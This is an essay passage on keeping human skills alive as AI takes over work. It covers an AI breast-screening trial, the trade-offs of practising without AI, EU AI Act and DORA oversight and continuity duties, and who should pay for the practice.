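If AI does a task better than people, somebody may suffer when people practise without it. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, without a significant increase in false alarms. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

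A clinic that screened 50,000 women a year could keep its radiologists in practice by having them read a tenth of the scans without AI. At the rates in the trial, it would miss about seven cancers a year that it would have found with AI. Some of these might never cause harm, and doctors might find others later while they were still treatable, but some women could die because of the delay, for the sake of a skill that mainly protected other patients.

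Medicine already accepts a similar trade-off when it lets trainee surgeons operate on patients, because otherwise nobody could replace the senior surgeons. But a supervisor can step in during an operation, whereas a missed cancer won't be caught unless someone checks the scan again. Patients should also know when they are part of such practice.

Radiologists can avoid most of this harm by practising on old scans with known outcomes, as British breast-screening readers already do in the PERFORMS scheme. They can also read a new scan alone before the AI checks it, so the patient still benefits from the AI. Programmers can repair deliberately broken copies of their software. Practice is harder to separate from patient care in colonoscopy, because the doctor has to move the camera and search the bowel at the same time. Examining the bowel again with AI would take longer and could be uncomfortable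 for the patient.

The case for practising on real patients also depends on how long a service can wait. Breast screening can usually stop for a few weeks without much harm, so the risk of a short outage alone would not justify missing seven cancers a year. Catching the AI's mistakes is a better reason to keep radiologists skilled, but they can do much of the practice this requires on old scans. An emergency department cannot postpone its work, so it has a stronger case for some supervised practice on real patients.

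### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions, education and medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

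These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Neither article explicitly requires overseers to be able to do the AI's job. A loan officer could be competent to question a model's decisions and stop it, yet unable to process the day's applications by hand. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as a technical way to make a system more robust. The text leaves open whether the "necessary competence" includes some unaided skill. A court might decide that it does, since it is hard to recognise a bad loan decision without knowing how to make a good one.

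The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers their computer systems in general, including AI. Article 11 requires firms to have continuity plans and test them at least once a year. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for any outside digital service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business and plan how to move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house.

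A bank could meet these requirements with a second AI system, or by running its own model, even if none of its staff could do the work by hand. The detailed rules that supplement DORA come closer to requiring human competence, because continuity tests must check whether staff, as well as systems, can respond adequately, but staff could do so by switching to a backup system. For services that cannot wait, regulators could close this gap by requiring firms to show in an unannounced drill that their staff can provide the minimum service without any AI.

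### Who could pay

Workers used to pay for much of this practice themselves. *The Capability Transfer* estimates, for an illustrative team, that workers financed 93% of the cost of building the expertise that AI now replaces. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI partly because they had a demanding apprenticeship that AI now lets others skip. If beginners no longer learn through ordinary work, somebody has to pay for practice that used to be part of the job.

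Firms have reason to pay for protection against failures that would hurt only them. Caosun and Aral suggest linking managers' bonuses to their staff's skills several years later, so that managers cannot benefit from higher output now and leave before the loss of skill becomes apparent. This could make firms more patient, but it would not make them count the benefits to other firms or the public.

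Legal requirements are better suited to failures that hit a whole industry at once. If every bank had to keep a fallback, none could undercut the others by abandoning its own, and customers would pay through slightly higher prices. Governments could also fund reserves for electricity or payments, as they already do for defence.

AI companies are unlikely to pay for the fallback voluntarily. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that the companies have no apparent economic incentive to discourage over-reliance on their products, and call for regulation and public information campaigns. They searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found about ten on threats to thinking and mental health, with none on deskilling. A tax on AI companies could raise money for training, but the companies would probably pass some of the tax on to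 customers, including those whose use of AI endangers no important skill.

Whoever pays would need to decide which skills to preserve. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University suggests that some skills should be "non-negotiable", such as checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. Schools could teach everyone these skills, but the skills would not enable anyone to run a power grid by hand. To preserve that kind of ability, a government would have to identify the services people cannot do without for long and pay for regular practice in the specific jobs that keep them running.
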